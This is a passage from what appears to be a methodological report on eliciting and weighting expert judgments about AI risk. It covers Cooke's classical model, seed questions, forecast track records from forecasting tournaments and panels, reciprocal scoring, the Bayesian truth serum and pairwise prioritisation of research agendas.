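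A combined estimate can also be far from what any of the experts believe. The adversarial collaboration ended with a median risk estimate of 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned participants. The mean of those medians is about 10% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%, neither of which is close to what either group believed. The same thing happens with ranges. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, imagine one expert who is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1 and another who is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their whole probability distributions keeps both possibilities.

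A funder with one budget may still need a single number. But publishing the individual answers next to it takes little extra work, and lets readers see whether the experts agreed or the number is a compromise between different views.

### Cooke's classical model

All these formulas treat every expert alike. To give better judges more weight, the organiser needs some way to identify them, and self-assessment doesn't work well. In the Great Barrier Reef study, participants' ratings of their own expertise were almost unrelated to their accuracy, with correlations between −0.01 and −0.17 (Hemming, *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*).

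The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed testing the experts instead. His classical model is the main form of calibrated elicitation, and organisers have used it for nuclear safety, food-borne disease, melting ice sheets and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. The experts answer seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn, as well as target questions, whose answers nobody knows. For each, they give three numbers:

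- a 5% quantile, which they think the true value has a 5% chance of falling below;
- a 50% quantile, or median;
- a 95% quantile, which they think it has a 95% chance of falling below.

These three numbers divide the possible values into four bins. For a well-calibrated expert, 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two, and 5% in the highest. If $s_k$ is the share that actually falls in bin $k$, $p_k$ is the expected share and $N$ is the number of seeds, the mismatch is

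$$T = 2N\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The analyst gets it by comparing $T$ to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose a researcher answers 20 seed questions, and the true values fall 4, 6, 6 and 4 in the four bins, where 1, 9, 9 and 1 would be expected. Since $N s_k$ is just the count in each bin,

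$$T = 2\left(4\ln\tfrac{4}{1} + 6\ln\tfrac{6}{9} + 6\ln\tfrac{6}{9} + 4\ln\tfrac{4}{1}\right) \approx 12.45$$

which gives a calibration score of about 0.006. Only about six in a thousand well-calibrated experts would have such bad luck. Eight of the 20 answers fell outside ranges that should have missed two, so the researcher's ranges are much too narrow. Such results are normal. About three-quarters of the 530 experts whose answers Cooke and colleagues analysed scored below 0.05.

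An expert could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the analyst takes an interval slightly wider than the one that covers all the experts' numbers (and, for a seed, the true answer). If $r_k$ is the share of that interval taken up by bin $k$, the score is

$$I = \sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}$$

averaged over the questions. It is zero for an expert who spreads the probability evenly over the interval and grows as the probability becomes more concentrated. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, calculate some examples for a percentage between 0 and 100. Quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and quantiles of 5, 15 and 25 score 1.21. But 15, 17 and 75 score 1.15 despite the wide range, because the expert puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

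An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, or zero if calibration is below a cutoff. Take three researchers and a cutoff of 0.05:

| Researcher | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.006 | 2.0 | 0.012 | 0% |
| B | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 57% |
| C | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 43% |

Without the cutoff, A would still get less than 2% of the weight, although A gave the most informative answers. Calibration mostly decides the weights because calibration scores often differ by factors of hundreds, while information scores rarely differ by more than a factor of a few. The group's answer to a target question is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. Software usually tries every possible cutoff and keeps the one whose weighted average scores best on the seed questions, which often leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

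The calibration score has some odd features. Hemming describes an expert whose 90% ranges contain exactly nine of ten true answers but who scores 0.003, because all nine lie below the expert's median. This expert consistently guesses too high but isn't overconfident. Hanea and Nane describe two experts with identical ranges on ten questions. One expert's medians exactly match four of the answers, yet that expert scores 0.39 and the other scores 0.83, because the model counts an exact match as falling in the lower bin. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into differences between scores that are all well above 0.05.

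### Do the weights help on new questions?

Early comparisons favoured Cooke's weights over equal weights, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out two flaws in those comparisons. They scored the combined estimates by calibration times information, the same formula that sets Cooke's weights, and they tested the weights on the same seed questions used to set them.

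Cross-validation removes the second flaw. The analyst sets the weights using some of the seeds and tests them on the rest, then repeats this with other splits. Robert Clemen did this for 14 studies, leaving out one seed at a time. Performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40.

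In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) reply that leaving out one seed is biased against performance weights. Removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight just when the analyst uses the weights to predict the answer to that question. They instead set the weights on 80% of the seeds, and performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of 33 newer studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended this to 49 studies, and performance weights scored higher in 42 of them. The combined score with performance weights was 1.63 times the score with equal weights, as a geometric mean over the studies.

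The gain from performance weights came entirely from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, where a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. Both scores are good, but someone who mainly wants to avoid surprises has no reason to prefer performance weights. The value of a narrower range depends on the decision, but multiplying the calibration score by the score for narrowness sets that value by convention.

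Results on other measures of success are more mixed. In an analysis of the older studies that Colson and Cooke describe, the weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of 75 million held-out predictions. This is good evidence from a measure that doesn't use Cooke's formula, though the predictions reuse the same few hundred questions. In the 49 newer studies, the medians of weighted distributions were 65% closer to the truth than a plain average of the experts' medians. But averaging the distributions with equal weights gave a 46% improvement, so the weights themselves added only about 13%. This comparison also didn't hold out any questions.

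### Small and related sets of seeds

Many studies use only ten seeds, and the chi-squared approximation is poor for so few. The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seeds, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every possible set of 13 seeds. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of them had weights that ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three seeds were left out.

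*Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) examines where the true answers fell in each expert's distribution in the same study. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variance and differences between experts less than 2%, so the same questions surprised almost all the experts.

Cooke and colleagues' main reply is that the differences between experts are real. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mixture of real experts' answers. If the experts didn't differ in skill, the real panel's average calibration score should beat 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies. It did in 20. They estimate that experts might be interchangeable in about a fifth of the panels.

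The shuffling test rules out pure noise, but not a lucky tendency. If every seed is about terrorist attacks in a different region, and attacks rise everywhere in the same year, an expert who always guesses high will look skilled on every seed. Shuffling will destroy that pattern just as it would destroy real skill. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, estimates that in three studies with related seeds, 18 to 21 questions contained only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If the 20 seeds in the worked example were equivalent to only 11 independent ones, $T$ would shrink to 6.85 and the researcher's calibration score would rise from 0.006 to about 0.08, which is above the usual cutoff. Cross-validation with a random split doesn't solve this, because related questions end up on both sides, so Calleo recommends keeping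 related seeds together.

The cutoff may do more harm than the weights. In Calleo's simulations with eight experts and 20 seeds, weights with an optimised cutoff ranged from 6% better than equal weights to 1% worse on new questions, while weights without a cutoff were 16–19% better. The simulations used a standard score for quantiles rather than Cooke's product. Cooke's theoretical reason for the cutoff is that it ensures experts do best by stating their honest beliefs when there are many seeds. But with 20 seeds or fewer, keeping more than one or two experts looks safer.

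### Seed questions for alignment researchers

Hanea and Nane prefer seeds from the experts' own field whose answers will appear soon after the elicitation, such as figures in an official report due next month. Past results are acceptable if the experts can't know them, and past results from a neighbouring field are a last resort. They recommend at least 15 seeds, in the same format as the target questions, and warn against turning them into a test of memory. Three sources could supply such questions about AI:

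- **Benchmark results.** What percentage will a company's next model score on a named benchmark? Answers arrive quickly and anyone can check them. A benchmark close to its maximum is a poor choice, because everyone can give a narrow range.
- **Unpublished experiments.** How far does a lie detector's accuracy fall when its developers apply it to a larger model? These questions are closest to the researchers' daily work, but some panel members may have heard the answer from a colleague.
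- **Replications.** How large will an effect from a published alignment paper be when another team repeats the experiment? This tests whether someone can recognise solid work, but an organiser might wait months for enough answers.

The problem of related seeds is especially severe for benchmark results. If AI progress speeds up, scores rise on nearly every benchmark, and researchers who expected fast progress look well calibrated on all of them. Calleo shows that if every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25 in how they surprise an expert, no number of seeds can be worth more than about 15 independent ones. At 0.5, the limit is about seven. An organiser would do better with five benchmarks, five experiments and five replications than with 50 benchmarks.

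The mix of seed questions also affects which experts get more weight. Questions about benchmark scores favour people who follow new models closely, while questions about probes favour people who train probes. The result would be easier to accept if a couple of researchers from rival agendas agreed on the seed questions before anyone answered them, though those researchers could no longer join the panel.

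AI studies that weight experts by calibration are hard to find. The IDEA protocol allows weighting by performance on seed questions, whose answers are already known, but in SaferAI's ransomware study Murray and colleagues compared experts only with the panel's consensus, which could itself be wrong. The closest precedent is *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019), which used Cooke's method to weight cybersecurity experts by their answers to general questions, such as how many new types of ransomware had appeared in the past year. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls calibration against ground truth "a key unresolved challenge".

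### From seeds to long-run risk

Cooke's method assumes that experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the target questions. This assumption is most plausible when the two sets of questions are nearly the same. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that asked experts to project rates of antibiotic resistance and used ten past rates of the same kind as seeds. A similar study about AI could ask experts to project a benchmark score in 2029 and use scores from early 2027 as seeds.

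The chance of extinction by 2100 is much further from any available seed. It is also the probability of a single event, whereas the classical model is designed for quantities. Cooke proposed a version for events, but Hanea and Nane report that few studies have used it and that it needs many more seeds. They also advise against mixing the two kinds of question, because skill at one format may not carry over to another. In a couple of studies, experts who were better at giving quantiles for separate quantities tended to be worse at judging how the quantities depended on one another. This matters here because judging whether several failures would happen together is a large part of judging the risk of a catastrophe.

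A defender of seed questions could answer that equal weights also rest on an untested assumption, that everyone is equally good at the target question. If a researcher's 90% ranges miss 40% of the time on experiments in their own field, that seems to be some reason to doubt their confidence about 2100, but it is a better reason to ask them to widen their ranges than to ignore their opinion. If an optimised cutoff left only one of the five researchers in the original example, the group's answer could be anything from 1% to 80%, depending on who had best predicted next month's benchmark scores.

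Seed questions could be more useful for parts of the problem than for the whole. An organiser who has broken a catastrophe into steps could use performance weights for near-term quantities, such as how often a monitoring system will miss sabotage by next year's models, and equal weights for steps that resemble nothing observable. Calculating the final figure a second time, with equal weights throughout, would show how much it depends on the seed questions. If the two figures differ a lot, the organiser can find which experts caused the difference and ask them for their reasoning.

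## Checking forecasts about AI against what happened

Cooke's method tests experts with seed questions whose answers become known within weeks or months. Since 2022, several groups have also recorded forecasts about AI, and some can now be checked. Most of the forecasters weren't alignment researchers, and most of the forecasts that can be checked are about what AI can do, not how dangerous it is.

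### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The adversarial collaboration later drew its sceptics from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters and half were domain experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the experts as typically working in university departments, research labs or think tanks. The tournament covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as well as AI, so many of the experts had never worked on AI or alignment.

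Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Next, the institute merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and everyone debated and forecast again. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

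*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's forecasts in four months of discussion, despite rewards for persuasion. The experts remained more pessimistic, especially about AI. At the end, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

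### Equal scores from opposite mistakes

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the outcomes of four questions about AI. Three were about scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was whether AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July.

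| Actual outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

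The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both AI and climate technology, which made them less accurate about AI but more accurate about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000. The superforecasters' errors seem to come more from a general habit of expecting little change than from a specific theory about AI.

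Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't beat the trend rule. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

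Scores like these are a poor guide to how well a person forecasts rare disasters. Someone who always predicts that nothing dramatic will happen can have an excellent record until the first disaster occurs.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A single tournament records what people thought in one year. The institute therefore started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025, with plans to survey the same people about once a month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. Each survey has five or six questions. Panellists give 25th, 50th and 75th percentile estimates for quantities, such as benchmark scores, and probabilities for events. They see past data and the resolution rule, and they write their reasons. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy and good explanations.

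The first three surveys included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

None of the four categories is alignment research, but the survey data put an upper limit on the share of alignment researchers. Murphy and colleagues recorded whether each expert had ties to effective altruism, a philosophical and social movement, and counted everyone whose work focuses on AI safety as having such ties. In the first survey, 28% of the experts had these ties, so at most 28% were alignment researchers, and probably far fewer. Only 14% of the people on the institute's original list had such ties, so the published results give respondents with ties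 less weight. This correction made little difference.

Weighting can't remove every bias from non-response. Of the about 4,000 people on Murphy and colleagues' full lists, 280 (7%) completed at least one survey. Weighting corrects the share of respondents with a given employer or affiliation, but an economist who agrees to answer monthly questions about AI may still think differently from one who doesn't.

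### Panel forecasts beside outcomes

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares many of the panel's forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Benjamin Todd writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025. The table combines his figures with the institute's.

| Question | Median expert's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
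| AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem or gives substantial help | 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | September 2026 |
| Best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

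AI passed the median expert's 2030 forecast for FrontierMath about four years early and reached the one for LiveCodeBench Pro about five years early. The programming result is weaker evidence than it looks. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out that the 33% score represents five problems out of 15. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different problems.

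Todd also reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 5.7%. Murphy and colleagues mention that the panel saw an outdated starting figure of 2% of work hours for 2024, which the researchers who produced it later revised to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Forecasters who started from 2% and answered 4% were predicting that AI use would double. If the 5.7% is comparable with the revised midpoint, AI use rose by only about 40%, so these forecasters may have underestimated its level and overestimated its growth.

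The forecasts about wider economic effects have been more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large changes in GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there haven't been any. But AI companies' income grew faster than expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

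Forecasts can also overestimate the speed of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own *AI 2027* scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed they had described. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026.

Panellists have changed their minds in the direction of the evidence. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 means an impact like the credit card's and 8 an impact like electricity's. The institute reports that among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average rose almost twice as much, which roughly halved the gap between the groups.

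### Forecasting one year ahead

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed its readers about what would happen by the end of 2025. It recruited most of the 421 respondents through its newsletter and social media. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the results with AI Digest and found that most respondents were early in their careers. Half expected AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Epoch AI considers these views fairly common in the AI safety community. The respondents may therefore think more like alignment researchers than LEAP's experts do, though few may have done alignment research.

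| Question | Known at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

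The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly by luck, because it combined two groups whose errors partly cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that scored about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low, and those made after it were about 10% too high.

Some respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure contained the answer. On the seven questions for which Epoch AI reports these ranges, about 77% of the ranges contained it, but the share was only 58% for revenue. The overall result is much better than that of the typical expert in Cooke's studies. Since everyone answered the same seven questions, one surprising outcome could make a hundred ranges miss at once, so the 906 ranges provide much less evidence than 906 independent forecasts would.

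People who expected extremely capable AI by 2030 forecast the benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected it later. The second group was very slightly more accurate.

The survey questions closest to risk were about whether OpenAI would raise its own danger ratings for AI models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. A fourth question, about AI's power to persuade people, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category. Any question that depends on a company's own ratings can become unresolvable in this way. Respondents also have to guess whether the company will be willing to publish bad news, and some thought OpenAI would be reluctant to.

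### The mathematics forecasts

In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. In September 2026, AI solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. In November, a mathematician working with Anthropic's internal models proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026).

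The median forecast of 2054 was 28 years too late, but it also implied a 50% chance of an earlier date. Judging the forecast requires knowing how much probability the researchers gave to the years up to 2026. In 2025, LEAP asked its experts for this kind of figure, and they gave a 10% chance by 2027. Events with a 10% chance sometimes happen, so this result alone can't show that the experts were badly calibrated. It is stronger evidence when combined with the other forecasts that were too slow. The exact median year also deserves little weight, because small changes in how AI Impacts asks its questions have moved its forecasts by decades.

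The wording of the question mattered here too. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) describes panellists who gave low probabilities because at least two years must pass between publication of a proof and the award of a prize. They thought this made 2027 and even 2030 almost impossible, however good AI became. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on a public forecasting website, requires an AI that works independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. A forecaster who expected AI to solve a problem soon could still have given a late date if they expected a journal to take a long time to publish the proof.

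Panellists' written reasons are therefore more informative than their numbers. Some of those who gave low probabilities argued that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, or that AI would need an entirely new architecture to produce deep new ideas. Many who gave high probabilities cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that a team there was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. The problem was later identified as Navier–Stokes, and a solution came about 20 months after the statement. An interviewer could now ask the panellists who made those arguments for low probabilities which of their other beliefs about AI rest on the same arguments.

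### One cause behind many errors

Like related seed questions, the four AI questions from the 2022 tournament are not independent, so counting the forecasts that were too slow overstates the evidence for the faster forecasters. All four depended heavily on how fast language models improved after 2022. Multiplying the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes, as one could if the questions were independent, would make the experts' forecasts fit the results about 65 times as well as the superforecasters' did. If the superforecasters misjudged only the pace of language models, the evidence is closer to that of a single question, on which the experts' forecasts fit between two and four times as well.

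Todd gives a similar explanation for the errors in 2025. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Todd also underestimated how fast low scores can rise. On many benchmarks, going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so scores that seem stuck near zero can soon become high.

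A good forecasting record in one area may also be weak evidence of accuracy in others. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that people known for predicting AI well have mostly been right about technology. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote years in advance, the technical predictions held up, but most of the political and cultural ones didn't. Whether AI leads to catastrophe depends on politics and culture as well as technology.

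### Fast progress and danger

In the tournament, more accurate forecasters did not worry more about AI. The correlations between short-term accuracy and beliefs about various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This is weak evidence that no relationship exists. The accuracy scores came from only 38 questions, many of them not about AI, so luck must have affected them a lot. Suppose only 20% of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, and that the true correlation between skill and concern was 0.3. The expected correlation in the data would be

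$$0.3 \times \sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.13$$

With 169 people, a correlation of that size would miss statistical significance more than half the time. The result does rule out a very strong relationship, and it gives funders and governments no reason to trust either side's estimate of extinction risk based on its record so far.

People who worry about AI could argue that the record supports their view anyway. If capabilities arrive decades earlier than most researchers expected, there is less time to make the systems safe. A superforecaster who considered catastrophe unlikely because dangerous systems seemed a long way off should now raise their estimate of its probability.

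Many sceptics have reasons besides slow AI progress for thinking the risk is low. In the adversarial collaboration, both the sceptics and the concerned group expected AI to outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. If a sceptic's risk estimate of 0.1% depends on people noticing the danger and responding, a higher benchmark score should change the estimate only to the extent that it means people have less time to respond. Someone who predicted both fast progress and disaster has so far been right about the progress.

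The absence of a catastrophe so far is even weaker evidence. Someone who puts the risk by 2100 at 30% might have put the risk before 2027 at 1%, while a sceptic put it at almost zero. The first person therefore gave a 99% chance of no catastrophe before 2027 and the sceptic nearly 100%, so the absence of one barely favours either of them.

### Near-term indicators

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and good proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find.

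An organiser can score forecasts of earlier events that should be more likely if the danger is real. Suppose a worried researcher gives a 40% chance that an AI company will lose control of one of its models for at least a day before 2030, and a sceptic gives 10%. If it happens, their Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.81, and if it doesn't, they are 0.16 and 0.01. Interviews like those behind *Conditional Trees* are one way to find such events.

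The score tests only the first half of the researcher's reasoning, not whether losing control for a day makes extinction more likely. The sceptic may agree with the researcher about the loss of control but disagree about extinction. People can also do well on near-term indicators by following AI news closely and having the right general view of how fast the field moves. Some indicators depend on one person's judgment. The next large set of tournament questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

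### Reciprocal scoring

Ezra Karger and other researchers proposed a method that doesn't need an outcome at all. In reciprocal scoring, the organiser divides forecasters into two groups that can't communicate and asks each person to predict the other group's median answer. If $x$ is a person's prediction and $m$ is the other group's median, the score could be

$$-(x-m)^2$$

where zero is best. This seems to reward conformity rather than truth. But if I think that the other group contains capable people who have the same evidence and are trying to predict my group in the same way, we need some answer to meet on, and the one best supported by the evidence is a natural choice. The 2022 tournament used this approach for questions too distant to check in time.

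The method works badly when people know different things. Suppose a researcher has seen an unpublished experiment that raises her estimate of a risk from 10% to 30%. She expects the other group, which hasn't seen it, to give a median estimate of 10%, so she will get the best score by answering 10%. The method therefore rewards her for withholding what she knows, which is a problem if the organiser wants to draw out tacit or private knowledge.

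Reciprocal scoring also rewards people for knowing what others think and for sharing their errors. If everyone remembers a famous researcher's estimate of 20%, both groups can give that number without thinking about the evidence. The right answer also depends on whose median is being predicted. Superforecasters predicting other superforecasters' median in 2022 would have needed to say 0.38%, while experts predicting other experts' median would have needed to say 3%. Both groups could have earned perfect scores, even though at least one was badly wrong.

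LEAP uses a related idea, asking experts to predict the panel's own future answers. The median expert gives an 80% chance that before 2100 most panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Panellists voting in the future can take account of new evidence, which two groups answering today can't. But the forecaster also has to predict how panellists will interpret the definition and who will still be on the panel. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second.

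### The Bayesian truth serum

The psychologist Drazen Prelec published another solution in 2004, the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of respondents will choose each answer. People earn more for an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted. If $\bar x_k$ is the share who chose answer $k$ and $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of the predicted shares, everyone who chose it gets an information score of

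$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}$$

Suppose an organiser asks many alignment researchers whether the most popular alignment method will fail on much stronger systems. 40% say yes, but the average prediction was that 25% would. Everyone who said yes earns

$$\ln\frac{0.40}{0.25} = \ln 1.6 \approx 0.47$$

This encourages honesty, even though respondents don't know in advance which answer will be surprisingly common, because people treat their own opinion as a small piece of evidence about what others think. For example, if 40% of respondents expect the method to fail and predict that 35% will share this view, while the rest predict 20%, the geometric mean of the predictions is 25%.

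A researcher in the first group who trusts her own prediction, and knows roughly how each group predicts, expects to earn about 0.36 for saying yes and −0.13 for saying no. A researcher in the second group expects about −0.11 for yes and 0.04 for no, so both expect to earn more by answering honestly. Those who honestly said no actually earn about −0.20, because more people disagreed with them than they had expected.

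The full score adds a second part that rewards good predictions of other people's answers. If a person predicts the shares $y_j$, it is

$$\alpha \sum_j \bar x_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}$$

where the organiser chooses the weight $\alpha$. The sum is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. With $\alpha = 1$, predicting 35% costs only about 0.005 here, while predicting 20% costs about 0.10.

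The Bayesian truth serum can draw out opinions that people hide because they think few colleagues share them, so it could help reveal what researchers really think of a respected colleague's agenda. But an honest opinion can be wrong. If a mistaken idea is more common in the field than researchers realise, the people who hold it will earn a high information score, while someone who is right about the method will lose points if their opinion is less common than expected.

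Prelec's argument for honesty also requires a large group whose members would draw the same conclusions from the same information, and the adversarial collaboration gives reason to doubt that people would do so about AI risk. In a panel of 12, one person changes an answer's share by about eight percentage points, so a few friends could agree to give the same unusual answer and make it surprisingly common. An organiser also learns little from the information score when everybody already knows what everybody else thinks. If the researchers had correctly predicted that 40% would say yes, both answers would have earned zero.

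## Judgments about which research to pursue

Judgments of priority are hard to check, because nobody sees what would have happened without the research. They are also harder to elicit than forecasts, because each one combines several estimates. Many funders separate a problem's importance (how much good it would do to solve it), its tractability (how much of it extra effort would solve) and its neglectedness (how little effort goes into it now). With suitable units, these multiply to give the value of one more researcher:

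$$\frac{\text{value}}{\text{researcher}} = \underbrace{\frac{\text{value}}{\text{share solved}}}_{\text{importance}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{share solved}}{\text{increase in effort}}}_{\text{tractability}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{increase in effort}}{\text{researcher}}}_{\text{neglectedness}}$$

Suppose that solving a problem would lower the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, that doubling the effort would solve a tenth of it, and that 50 people work on it. One more person adds 2% to the effort and lowers the risk by $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.004$ points. If 500 people worked on it, one more would lower the risk by 0.0004 points. The best choice also depends on personal fit. Someone who is three times as productive at interpretability as at theory should probably choose interpretability, even if theory is twice as valuable for the average researcher.

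A researcher who says that interpretability matters most could be relying on any of these estimates. An interviewer can at least ask separately what the field should do more of and what the researcher should do next.

### Ratings, choices and ratios

Ratings are the quickest format. Each respondent scores each research area, say from 1 to 5, and the organiser averages the scores. But a 4 from a generous rater may mean the same as a 3 from a strict one, and the scores don't show whether a 5 is slightly better than a 4 or ten times better.

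In a pairwise choice, the researcher only says which of two agendas should get the next $1 million. Economists who study health and the environment often use such choices, according to *a peek at pairwise preference estimation in economics*. The usual way to turn them into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agenda $i$ a positive strength $v_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{v_i}{v_i+v_j}$$

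The analyst estimates the strengths that make the observed choices most likely. If 75% of researchers choose A over B, A is three times as strong as B. If 80% choose B over C, B is four times as strong as C. A is then 12 times as strong as C, so the model predicts that $12/13$ of researchers, or 92%, will choose A over C. If only 60% do, no set of strengths fits all three percentages, and the researchers may be judging A and C by a different standard.

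Strength in this model reflects how consistently people choose one option over another, not how much more valuable that option is. If A is 1% better than B and everybody notices, everybody chooses A, and its estimated strength becomes infinite. If A is either a hundred times better than B or useless, depending on a disputed assumption, the choices may split evenly, giving the two equal estimated strengths.

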